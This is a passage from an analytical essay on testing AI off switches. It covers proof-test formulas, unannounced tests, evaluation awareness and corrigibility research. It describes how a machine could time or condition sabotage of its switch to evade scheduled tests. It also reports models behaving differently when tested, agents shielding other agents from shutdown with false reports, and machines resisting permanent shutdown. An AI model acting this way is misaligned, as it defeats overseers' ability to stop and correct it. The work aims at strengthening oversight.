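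In 506 of the 632 incidents without an available stop, Perez recorded a legal or institutional gap. The technical means existed, but nobody had the authority to use them or to require their use. In the other 126, someone would have had to develop the technology. The result depended heavily on the kind of system and harm.

| Kind of incident | Legal or institutional element missing | Technology missing |
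|---|---:|---:|
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| System that acts largely by itself | 5 | 30 |

(The last row overlaps with the others, because it sorts incidents by the system's autonomy instead of the harm.)

The overall result depends partly on how Perez classified deepfakes and other AI-generated content shared on platforms. He counted these as legal gaps, though he acknowledged that nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance. Someone who gave this difficulty more weight would count many of them as technical gaps.

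The pattern is the reverse for the machines that the off-switch claim is mainly about. In 30 of the 35 incidents in the last row, the missing element was technical, including 15 with vehicles, 8 with robots and 6 with software agents. The numbers are small, and judgments about autonomy were among the least reliable in the study, but the results suggest that giving officials the power to order a shutdown would not have been enough in most of these cases, because there was no adequate switch.

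Resistance was very rare, and Perez identified two cases. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Perez's data end in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

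## What regular testing of an off switch can detect

Nobody knows whether an off switch still works until somebody presses it, however well an operator has placed it. Factories therefore test their off switches on a schedule, and engineers use a simple formula to work out how often they need to do so. The formula works well for worn parts, but it doesn't account for a machine that can choose when to interfere with the switch.

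### A monthly press of the red button

*Functional and Safety Inspection*, a manual page from the robot maker Universal Robots, tells owners to test a robot arm's safety functions every month. To test the emergency stop on the teach pendant, the handheld panel used to program the arm, somebody presses the button, checks that the robot stops and cuts power to its joints, and then powers it on again. The manual warns that safety functions may stop working if nobody tests them regularly.

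Drivers use their brakes every few minutes, so they soon notice if the brakes weaken. But if nobody presses an emergency stop for years, its contacts can weld together without anyone noticing. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, calls such a fault an undetected dangerous failure. The chance that a switch has such a fault grows over time until somebody finds and repairs it.

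Most tests find no fault. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen and Rausand consider a component that develops two hidden faults per million hours. If it is tested once a year, about 56 years will pass on average before a test finds a fault. Someone who owns only one switch like this could easily conclude that testing is a waste of time, but a site with 25 of these components can expect a failed test about every other year.

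### How often to test for ordinary faults

Let λ be the rate at which hidden dangerous faults occur and T the time between tests. If a test has just shown that the switch works, the chance that it has failed by a later time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is small. This chance rises from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next. The average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the switch does not work when somebody needs it, is therefore about half of the maximum:

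(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2.

Suppose a switch develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years on average. With yearly tests, the average probability that the switch doesn't work is 0.02 × 1/2 = 1%, and with monthly tests it is about 0.08%. If nobody tests the switch for ten years, the probability that it no longer works rises to about 18%. For ordinary faults, monthly tests therefore make it very likely that the mechanism works, which is premise 4 of the off-switch claim.

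The formula assumes that faults occur at random and at a constant rate, that each test reveals every hidden fault, and that somebody repairs them quickly. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call the assumption that tests reveal every fault "overly optimistic" for many applications, because realistic tests are often infeasible or even dangerous. HSE gives the example of canisters of powder for suppressing explosions, which a full test would destroy.

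HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses made-up figures to show how much an incomplete test can miss. A valve that must close in an emergency develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.016 a year, and the plant stops for a full test only every four years. The average probability of failure is 3.2%. Staff can move the valve partway every three months without stopping the plant, which reveals faults that account for 0.009 of the 0.016 a year and lowers the probability to about 1.5%. But even a partial test every hour could not bring it below 1.4%, because the other faults can stay hidden for up to four years, until the next full test.

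HSE adds that tests should be much more frequent than real emergencies, so that a test reveals a fault before an emergency does. Monthly tests are easily frequent enough for a robot that needs an emergency stop once in ten years, but hardly so for a developer whose AI agents cause a serious incident every couple of months.

### A machine that chooses when to disable its switch

Lundteigen and Rausand describe the average probability of failure on demand as both the chance that a safety device fails when someone needs it and the share of time it is out of action. The two are the same for a corroded contact, because corrosion is unrelated to when emergencies happen, but they can differ widely if the machine interferes with its switch. A switch that is disabled for two days a year is out of action only 0.55% of the time, less than the 1% for a sound switch tested yearly. But if the machine misbehaves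 only on those two days, the switch fails every time anyone needs it.

Tests on a fixed schedule detect an off switch that stays broken, but they miss interference that begins and ends between tests. For example, if a test takes place on the first of every month, a machine that chooses when to disable its switch for two days can avoid detection by disabling it on the 10th and restoring it on the 12th.

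Unannounced tests are harder to avoid. If they come at random, on average once every m days, the chance of at least one test during an episode of d days is

1 − e^(−d/m).

If a machine disables its off switch for two days, tests that average one every 30 days have a 6% chance of detecting it, and tests that average one every 7 days have a 25% chance. A machine that does this repeatedly will probably be caught before long. After 12 such episodes, even the monthly tests have a 55% chance of having caught it at least once. But either schedule would probably miss a single episode, and the machine may need only one to do serious harm.

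Testers can keep the timing unpredictable by drawing lots every morning, with the same chance of a test each day whether or not there was one the day before. If they instead picked one random day in each calendar month, the machine could sabotage the switch after that month's test with no risk of another until the next month began.

Random timing makes ordinary faults take longer to find. With a test exactly every 30 days, a fault goes undetected for 15 days on average. If the tests come at random with the same average gap, this rises to 30 days, because a fault is more likely to occur during a long gap than a short one. The average probability of failure for the switch with λ = 0.02 then doubles, from 0.08% to 0.16%. A sensible operator would keep the fixed monthly test to detect corrosion and welded contacts, and add unannounced tests to detect interference.

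A second switch also helps less against interference than against wear. If two switches fail independently and either can stop the machine, Lundteigen and Rausand give the probability that both have failed as (λT)²/3. With λ = 0.02 and yearly tests, this is about 0.013%, compared with 1% for one switch. But if a tenth of the faults affect both switches at once, the probability rises to about 0.11%, nearly all of it from the shared faults. A machine that can reach both switches is such a shared cause of failure. Testing the two on different dates helps somewhat, since a machine that disables both has to avoid twice as many tests.

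### Whether the risk of detection would deter a machine

A test that catches only a quarter of episodes could still prevent most of them, if the machine takes the risk into account. Suppose the coffee robot's errand lasts two days and the robot would keep its switch disabled throughout. As before, leaving the switch alone yields 0.90, and disabling it yields 0.99 if nobody finds out. If detection costs the robot the whole task and has a chance q, disabling yields

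(1 − q) × 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 − q.

This is less than 0.90 whenever q is above 9%.

| Tests | Chance of detection | Value of disabling the switch (0.90 for leaving it alone) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed, monthly | 0% | 0.99 |
| Unannounced, one in 30 days on average | 6% | 0.93 |
| Unannounced, one in 7 days on average | 25% | 0.74 |

Unannounced tests therefore deter this robot only if they happen, on average, more often than about once every 21 days, so weekly tests are frequent enough but monthly ones are not.

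The result depends heavily on how long the robot needs the switch to be disabled. For a ten-minute errand, weekly tests would catch the sabotage about once in a thousand tries. Deterrence would require a test every 105 minutes, which nobody would tolerate in a working robot.

Whether regular tests deter the robot also depends on how likely it thinks a shutdown is. If it expects a 50% chance of being switched off, leaving the switch alone is worth only 0.50 to it, so it will disable the switch despite weekly tests. Deterring it would take a detection chance above 49%, or a test about every three days. This is a serious weakness because a machine that has already done something wrong has good reason to expect a shutdown, so the tests deter it least when its operators are most likely to need the switch.

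Operators could increase the penalty for detection. If a robot that tampers loses this job and four later ones of equal value, a 1.8% chance of detection is enough to deter it, and the monthly tests deter it too. This works only if the robot cares about later jobs. A heavier penalty also gives the robot more reason to prefer conditional sabotage, in which the switch passes every test.

This reasoning assumes that the machine knows about the tests and weighs the chance of being caught, which current AI systems may not do. In the Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiments, some models behaved better when they believed that people were watching, so the prospect of detection can evidently affect behavior. But those experiments don't show how often an off switch would have to be tested, and the 9% threshold comes entirely from the numbers assumed for the coffee robot.

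### Testing the whole path from the button to the stopped machine

A safety system usually has one part that detects the problem, one that decides what to do, and one that acts. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that the system fails if any part fails, so when the parts' chances of failure are small, the system's chance of failure is roughly their sum. An off switch has a similar path, which on a robot runs from the button through the wiring and the contactor to the motors and brakes. A lamp that lights up when someone presses the button shows only that the first part works, so Universal Robots has the tester watch the arm.

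For a software agent, the path is longer and there is no arm to watch. OpenAI's Control Room, announced on November 9, 2026, is an example. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* explains how it works. Every research job has an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and rejects the request if someone has stopped it. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect, because the system stores recent permissions temporarily to handle the traffic.

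If Control Room breaks down, the engines refuse all requests. Like a cut cable in a factory emergency stop, this failure is obvious immediately, without a proof test. But a fault can stay hidden if an engine never requests permission. OpenAI continuously checks for such unauthorized engines, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, but it has not published an independent assessment showing that it has closed every way around the system.

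A thorough test of such a switch would stop a busy job without warning, then check whether any engine the job had been using still produces model output after 35 seconds. It would also check what else continues. CIOL notes that the research program may keep running after Control Room has stopped the job, even though it gets no more output from the model. This is harmless if the program merely waits, but it matters if the program already has a list of instructions from the model and keeps carrying them out.

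### Inspectors who do not rely on the machine

A tester who asks the system whether it has stopped is relying on the system being tested. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* warns that a quiet dashboard can suggest that the problem is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. It is better to check where the effects would appear, such as in a bank's own payment records, the network equipment, or the chips' power use. Gulf News also cites August guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which says that emergency controls may need to cut an agent's network access and its links to the computers running its model, as well as stopping the agent's own processes. Testers need to check each of those cuts separately.

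Inspection can find some things that pressing the button does not. An inspector who opens the cabinet may see an extra wire not yet connected to anything. Inspectors can also compare a shutdown program's code with a reference copy that the machine cannot change. Any unexplained difference is a reason to stop the machine, even if the switch has just passed its test.

People should probably do this testing themselves, or at least check a good part of it. Some of OpenAI's checks on Control Room use AI agents, which can search a large and changing system much more often than staff could. However, the experiments on shutdowns of other models found that AI agents sometimes disable another agent's shutdown mechanism or give false reports to protect that agent, so an agent should not be the only inspector of a switch that could be used on other agents. The company that sells a system may also be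 too easily satisfied with its own switch. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports that California's governor has asked for recommendations on shutdown mechanisms whose effectiveness outsiders would continually verify.

### Drills for the staff

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows why testing the equipment alone is not enough. According to CIOL, an agent in a training run found a gap in the network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes later, and a human reviewer acknowledged it about three minutes after that. But the run only stopped roughly two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI attributed the delay to confusion over whether the monitoring system should have stopped the run automatically.

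A switch that works in 35 seconds would have been of little use while nobody was sure who should use it. A drill might have exposed that confusion, but pressing the button every week would not have. An organizer could send staff a realistic alert at 3 a.m. and time how long the job takes to stop. The drill would show whether the person on call has the authority and the password, and whether each person thinks that somebody else, or a computer, will act. When several companies control parts of the system, staff can also use the drill to practice answering the questions Feldgoise and colleagues raise about who owns each switch and how to reach them.

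Staff who know that the alert is a drill will find it easy to stop the job. If they don't know, the organizer learns more about their willingness to stop it, but they may interrupt valuable work unnecessarily. A compromise is to announce that drills will happen sometime during the year and accept that a few will interrupt real jobs.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* (2026) proposes a "stand-down drill" before an organization gives AI agents access to its systems. After the order to stop, testers check that the agents have stopped all activity and can no longer get into any system. They test the agents while they are working as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they can do together. The July attack supports this proposal, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be working separately.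 But passing once before deployment is weak evidence about a system that later gains new tools and accounts, so an organization would have to repeat the drill after each such change.

The campaign group ControlAI suggests a much larger test in *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, in which all advanced AI services would shut down for five minutes every six months and companies that did not comply would face penalties. ControlAI models this on the Moscow–Washington hotline, whose operators send test messages every hour. The drill would show whether companies and governments can coordinate a stop, which no company can test alone. It would be a weak test for interference, because an AI could easily work around two known dates a year. Five minutes is also too short to show whether the stop would last, for instance if an agent had scheduled a program to restart it an hour later.

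### What testing costs and what it can damage

ControlAI's drills would take only ten minutes a year, but stopping everything at once would be far more disruptive than that suggests. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro, in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, that suddenly losing a model could disrupt dependent work overnight. The article also reports that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few models. During the Fable shutdown, customers could at least switch to Anthropic's other models, whereas a drill covering all advanced services would leave them with no substitute. Operators could instead disconnect one group of computers at a time, but like the partial test of HSE's valve, this would leave some faults undetected, including any that appear only when everything has to stop together.

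Testing a robot's off switch also carries a physical danger. According to OSHA, studies in Sweden and Japan found that many robot accidents happen during programming, maintenance, testing and similar work, when people may be within reach of the arm. In one typical accident, an employee tripped a power switch by mistake while a colleague was servicing the robot, and the arm struck the colleague's hand. Testing weekly instead of monthly raises the number of stops and restarts from 12 to 52 a year, so the tester should make sure that everyone, including the tester, is outside the robot's reach.

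Some tests also take the switch out of service. If the machine keeps running for an hour while staff work on its switch, a monthly test adds one hour in 730, or about 0.14%, to the average probability of failure. That is more than the 0.08% from hidden faults in the earlier example. With weekly tests, hidden faults contribute only 0.02%, but the testing adds about 0.6%. Testing more often would then make the switch less reliable against ordinary faults, although it would improve the chance of catching a machine that interferes. Weekly tests would also disconnect the switch for 52 hours a year, and a machine that could detect the work would know when. The machine should therefore be off during such work, or have a second switch in service.

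Staff can also forget to reconnect the switch after a test. Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests*, an article for industrial engineers, includes returning the system to service as a step in the test procedure, followed by comparing the new results with earlier ones. Pressing the button again after the last wire is reconnected is a good way to end a test of an off switch.

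## What a test shows when the machine can react to it

Pressing the switch in a test gives good evidence of whether a contact has corroded, because corrosion has the same effect in a test as in an emergency. But a machine could sabotage the switch so that it fails only in a real emergency, and a test would not detect this conditional sabotage. This is the main objection to regular testing, and it applies to any machine that can both alter its switch and tell a test from an emergency.

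### Volkswagen's emissions software

In a well-known case of machines that behaved well only under test, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. About 590,000 cars sold in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, had such software.

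Volkswagen's software needed no special equipment to recognize a test. It used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the EPA violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. These inputs closely matched the official test procedure. The agency tested the cars on rollers in a laboratory, and critics called its procedure predictable, according to *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating* (Daly and Krisher, 2015).

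Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring emissions on real roads. Regulators confronted Volkswagen with the findings in May 2014, but the company admitted to cheating only in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. An EPA official disputed that his agency had needed outside help to catch the cheating, and pointed out that European regulators had been looking into on-road emissions since 2012. Either way, discovering it took a different kind of test, because the cars could have passed the laboratory test every week for seven years.

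The Volkswagen case shows that a few ordinary sensors can be enough to recognize a predictable test. It does not show that a machine would sabotage its own switch, because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software. Arnold and Scheutz compare the case to AI and warn that a test is only as good as the assurance that neither a person nor the system itself has adjusted the system to pass it. Even if a robot has no motive to cheat, a company that must pass a switch test before it can sell the robot might have a motive much like Volkswagen's.

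### What one passed test changes

Suppose an operator thinks there is an 80% chance that a switch is sound, a 10% chance that the machine has disabled it outright, and a 10% chance of conditional sabotage. The operator presses the button and the machine stops.

| State of the switch | Before any test | Chance of passing a test | After one pass | After 100 passes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sound | 80% | 100% | 89% | 89% |
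| Disabled | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Conditionally sabotaged | 10% | 100% | 11% | 11% |

Of 100 such switches, 80 work, 10 are disabled and 10 are conditionally sabotaged. The test exposes the disabled ones, leaving 90 that pass, of which 10 are conditionally sabotaged. When a switch passes, the operator should therefore raise the estimated chance of conditional sabotage from 10% to 11%, because the test has ruled out one of the alternatives. The test is still worth doing, since a pass raises the chance that the switch will work in an emergency from 80% to 89%. Further tests can raise that chance only by catching new faults.

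Tests reveal more about a machine that interferes at random, whether or not a press is real. If it defeats a fraction f of all presses, the chance that it passes 12 tests in a row is (1 − f)¹². This chance is 5% when f is 22%, so a year of clean monthly tests rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above 22%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 clean tests, or about 25 years of monthly presses.

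OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the safety testing of one of the company's models, similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

The 10% figure for conditional sabotage is an assumption, and the right figure varies greatly between machines. It is practically zero for a dishwasher, so if the switch works in a test, it will probably work outside one too. For an AI agent, the figure depends on whether the agent can reach the switch, has a reason to interfere, and can recognize a test. Researchers have measured the ability to recognize tests, though not tests of off switches.

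### How well AI systems recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to tell when it is being tested. Researchers often measure it by showing a model records of tests and of ordinary use and asking which are which. The usual score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test record as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen record of ordinary use. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1.

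In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 across nine leading models, and up to 0.95 for records of agents at work. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested 12 newer models on different records and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months.

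Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice without being asked, provided that the models answer honestly. A model's written reasoning gives a lower limit, because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, describes an OpenAI study of six models. In 57% to 84% of test runs, and in 5% to 24% of comparable real use, the models wrote that they were being tested. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model did not always put its awareness of being tested into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that signals inside six openly available models distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, with scores above 0.7.

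Recognizing a test does not always make a model behave better. In OpenAI's study of whether models respect warnings, all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. The models succeeded in 61% of runs when they guessed correctly, but in 23% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. A failed switch test could therefore also be misleading if the model took the shutdown for an obstacle it was supposed to overcome, as Gemini sometimes seemed to do in Google DeepMind's experiment.

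A small experiment found the more worrying pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behavior. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and cheating on a task is very different from tampering with a switch. Still, conditional sabotage would require this sort of difference between behavior in tests and elsewhere.

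A machine that sometimes mistakes a test for an emergency is easier to catch. In the earlier example, suppose the machine makes this mistake in one test out of ten, causing a conditionally sabotaged switch to fail. After 12 passes, the chance of conditional sabotage falls from 11% to about 3%. If the machine makes the mistake once in a hundred tests, the chance falls only to 10%.

The machine could avoid such mistakes by letting the switch work whenever it can't tell whether it is being tested. But then the switch would also work in any emergency that the machine thought might be a test. Current models often seem to mistake real use for tests. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, six models labeled real coding sessions as tests about half the time.

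### The restart problem

A machine can pass every test and still resist a real shutdown, even if it has sabotaged nothing. When operators switch off a machine for a test, they usually switch it on again a few minutes later. If the machine expects this, it has little reason to resist, so its compliance is weak evidence of what it would do if they meant to switch it off for good.

Suppose the coffee robot sees someone about to press its switch. Coffee that arrives on time is worth 1, and coffee delayed by a short test is worth 0.995. Resisting the press always works but reduces the value by 0.01.

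- **Test followed by a restart:** allowing the press yields 0.995 and resisting it yields 0.99.
- **Permanent shutdown:** allowing the press yields 0 and resisting it yields 0.99.

The robot allows the test and resists the permanent shutdown. It does not need to hide anything, or even know that it is being tested, as long as it expects a restart. A hundred successful tests would show only that the robot loses less from a short pause than from resisting. If it were unsure about the restart, it would let someone press the switch only if it thought the chance of a permanent shutdown was below about 0.5%.

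Riedl and Harrison (2017) make a similar point in *Enter the Matrix* about robots that learn from rewards. If interruptions are rare and the robot can easily get back to earning rewards, it may never learn to disable its button. According to the press summary of Palisade's research, models interfered more when told they would never run again, which also fits this reasoning.

For many purposes, a machine only needs to comply with a temporary stop. Most emergency stops end with a restart, and even the shutdown of Fable and Mythos lasted less than three weeks. The restart problem matters when people want to retire a machine, delete it or retrain it with a different goal.

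To test for that, operators would sometimes have to make a shutdown permanent. Scrapping a robot to test its switch is expensive. A developer can end a running copy of an AI model cheaply, but the copy may have little reason to resist if it expects other copies to finish its work. It may also doubt an announcement that the shutdown is permanent, especially if it suspects a test.

### What repeated tests teach a learning machine

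Some robots keep learning while they work. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries different actions and gradually takes more often the ones that bring more reward. Each test interrupts its work and reduces the reward it receives, so a long series of tests could teach it to interfere with the switch.

Riedl and Harrison simulated a robot that moved around a grid, earning 10 points for each step it spent in one particular square and losing a point for each step elsewhere. A simulated person sometimes pressed a red button, which moved the robot away from that square. When the presses began only after training, the robot never disabled the button and earned 5,655 points in a trial of 1,000 steps. When the presses happened during training, the robot learned to walk to the button, disable it and return to the square, and it earned 9,945 points, only 22 fewer than if nobody had ever pressed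 the button. Regularly testing a machine that is still learning could therefore cause the interference that the tests are meant to detect.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside for a larger reward. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. The robot may therefore learn to stay inside, although its designers wanted it not to treat the interruptions as part of the task. The paper shows that some learning methods avoid this problem.

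Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in how they respond to an interruption. Both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, the machine moves this estimate toward a target that combines the reward r just received with the value of what comes next, in the new situation s′. A factor γ, less than 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

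- **Q-learning target:** r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) among all the actions a′ available next.
- **Sarsa target:** r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the machine actually takes next.

The numbers here come from an example in Orseau and Armstrong's proof, but the setting is invented. A robot can stay in a storeroom and earn 0.9 a step, or go to a loading bay and earn 1 a step. In the bay, an operator stops it half the time, and it earns nothing on those steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, staying in the storeroom is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + …, or 1.8. Working in the bay would be worth 2 if nobody interrupted the robot.

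A robot that uses Q-learning values going to the bay at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, even if the operator stops it on the next step, because the formula uses the best available action rather than the one the operator forces. The robot therefore keeps going to the bay. Sarsa uses the forced stop, which is worth only 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The target is then 1.5 after a stop and 2 otherwise, or 1.75 on average, and it falls further once the robot takes later stops into account. Since 1.75 is less than 1.8, a robot that uses Sarsa learns to avoid the bay. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by changing Sarsa slightly so that, when someone interrupts the robot, the formula uses an action the robot would have chosen itself.

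News coverage, such as Myers, in *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence*, presented the work as a new off switch. In fact Orseau and Armstrong take the switch for granted and study what a machine learns from its use. Their result also leaves out several things that matter for regular testing:

- It does not cover interruptions at known times, such as every night at 2 a.m. Orseau and Armstrong say that these may need "a completely different solution". A test every Monday falls into this category.
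- They could not say whether every learning method can be made safe in this way. They mention policy search, which adjusts a machine's behavior directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers commonly train language models with methods of this kind.
- The proof allows a press to have no effect now and then, because a machine that people always stopped in the same situation could not learn what to do there. The chance of this can start small and must shrink toward zero, but it is an awkward feature in an off switch.
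- The interruptions are temporary, so the result does not solve the restart problem.

The result also applies only to what a machine learns from being interrupted. A language model may know from its training text what an off switch does, before anyone has switched it off.

### Moving an interrupted robot into a simulation

Riedl and Harrison propose hiding the interruption from the robot. Pressing their button halts the robot's body and lets a person steer it by remote control. Meanwhile, the robot's software receives input from a virtual copy of its surroundings and controls a virtual body. The software keeps earning simulated rewards, so it has no loss of reward to associate with the button.

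Ending the interruption is harder, because the person may have moved the robot far from its work. If the software regained control of the robot there, it would lose reward on the way back and might learn from that loss. Riedl and Harrison therefore copy the software, turn off learning in the copy, and use the copy to move the robot back to its work. The original stays in the simulation until the robot reaches a place that earns the highest reward so far.

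In their grid, a robot with this button earned the full 9,967 points and never disabled it, although it spent 263 steps away from its square. Without the careful return, the robot earned 9,758 points, and in a slightly different layout it disabled the button every time.

This arrangement depends on a convincing simulation. If the task is harder there than in the real world, the robot may learn to avoid the button, and if it is easier, the robot may learn to seek it out. A busy street or a company's computer network is harder to simulate than a grid. Riedl and Harrison also assume that the robot cannot inspect or change the circuits and code that switch it between the real world and the simulation, and they offer no guarantee if it can. The software keeps running after the button is pressed, so the method is better suited to a robot that could cause physical harm than to an AI system that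 could do harm through a network.

Arnold and Scheutz propose testing a copy of the system, which also keeps the original from learning about tests. But if the copy passes only because it recognized the test, the original can probably recognize tests too, and the result would clear the original to continue.

### How to make a passed test mean more

Operators can make tests less predictable, make them more like real shutdowns, or rely on a switch that the machine cannot alter, each of which addresses a different weakness.

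Unannounced tests counter sabotage that depends on a known schedule or procedure. The EPA responded to Volkswagen in much this way. In a letter to manufacturers, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, Bunker (2015) announced that the agency might test any vehicle under conditions drivers could reasonably expect in normal use. The letter did not list the new driving cycles, so manufacturers could not program a car to recognize them. But an unannounced test is of little use if the machine can detect, once the test begins, that nothing is wrong and that the person at the switch looks relaxed.

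A test identical to a real shutdown would remove those signs as well. If operators press the switch every month and a real emergency comes once in ten years, only about one press in 121 is real. A machine that cannot tell which one cannot make the switch fail only in emergencies. It could make the switch fail on a random tenth of presses, but it would then have a 72% chance of being caught within a year and would block only one emergency shutdown in ten. Because any sabotage would have to be random, each test in which the switch worked would again be evidence that it would work in an emergency.

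Tests probably cannot imitate real conditions perfectly, however. According to Infobae, OpenAI has found that surroundings realistic enough for one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic but admits that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect. The machine can also take its own conduct into account. If it has just broken into another company's servers, it has good reason to think that the next shutdown is real, and testers cannot recreate that situation without letting it do something similar. A simulation like Arnold and Scheutz's could stage the misconduct safely, but only if the machine believed the simulation was real.

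The most dependable remedy is a switch that the machine cannot alter and that inspectors can fully understand. A hard-wired contactor opens when the current stops, regardless of who pressed the button or why. Inspectors who have checked that the circuit contains nothing else, and that the machine cannot reach it, can treat conditional sabotage as very unlikely. If the chance of such sabotage is 0.1% instead of 10%, and the chance of a broken switch is still 10%, one successful press raises the chance that the switch works from 89.9% to about 99.9%, so an ordinary test is enough even if the machine recognizes it.

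This restores confidence in premise 4, which concerns the mechanism, but only partly in premise 5, because the machine could still keep people away from the button or talk them out of pressing it. Inspection is also harder for an AI system in a data center. The switch there may be software that runs on many computers and that engineers change every week, so an inspector's findings may soon be out of date.

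## Designing machines that have no reason to interfere

A hard-wired switch is difficult to sabotage, but a machine with a reason to keep running can still block the way to the button or argue with the operator. Some researchers have therefore tried to secure premise 5 by designing machines that gain nothing from interfering. If this succeeded, tests of the switch would also be more informative, because the machine would have no reason to treat a test differently from an emergency.

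### What a shutdown button should do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out what they would want from a machine with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. Any machines or programs that it creates also obey shutdown commands.
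5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Corrigibility in this sense also includes not deceiving or manipulating the programmers, and repairing broken safety measures or at least reporting them. Such reports would alert whoever maintains an off switch to many faults before the next test.

Even the requirement to shut down is hard to state precisely. If the machine is halfway through constructing a building, stopping its heavy equipment at once could endanger people nearby. But if it had to take down the unfinished building first, parts of the machine would have to keep running for hours or days.

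Soares and colleagues consider it generally unsatisfactory to meet these requirements by penalizing the machine for deceiving people or blocking the button. The machine would still benefit from misleading its programmers, so the penalty would only encourage it to look for ways of influencing them that the definition of deception does not cover. The researchers would rather build a machine that never starts looking for such ways, even if they expected the search to fail.

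### Paying a machine for being stopped

For the coffee robot, the right reward for being switched off changed as it worked. Stuart Armstrong proposed a method called utility indifference that keeps adjusting the reward. *Corrigibility*, which he wrote with Soares and colleagues, analyzes a variation on it.

Let N be the machine's score for its normal task and S its score for shutting down properly. If it takes action a and nobody presses the button, it gets N. If somebody presses the button, it gets S + f(a), where

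f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a].

E stands for expected value. The first term gives the machine the reward it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second cancels the reward it expects from shutting down. Its expected total is therefore E[N | no press, a], whether or not someone presses the button.

For the coffee robot, leaving the switch alone is now worth 1 and disabling it is worth 0.99, even if a shutdown is almost certain. If the robot spills half the coffee, the compensation falls to 0.5 along with the value of the delivery. The robot also shuts down when someone presses the button. Its actions after the press can't change the compensation, so it can add to its total only by raising S.

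But the robot has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it notices corrosion in the contacts, and cleaning them would lower its score from 1 to 0.99. It will ignore the corrosion. If the designers subtracted 1,000 points from S for failing to stop, the compensation would also rise by 1,000, and the robot would still ignore the corrosion. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that the machine will not give up any part of its normal score, however small, to preserve its ability to shut down.

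In one example, a machine writes new software to control heavy construction equipment. If making the equipment obey shutdown commands takes any extra effort, the machine leaves that feature out. This failure is serious because Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists preserving the switch as the first aim of this line of research.

A machine might even remove the switch. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) points out that, under a simpler form of compensation, a machine might find another use for the button's hardware or computing resources. The same can happen with the formula above. If the coffee robot could gain 0.001 by using the switch's wiring for something else, it would take the wiring.

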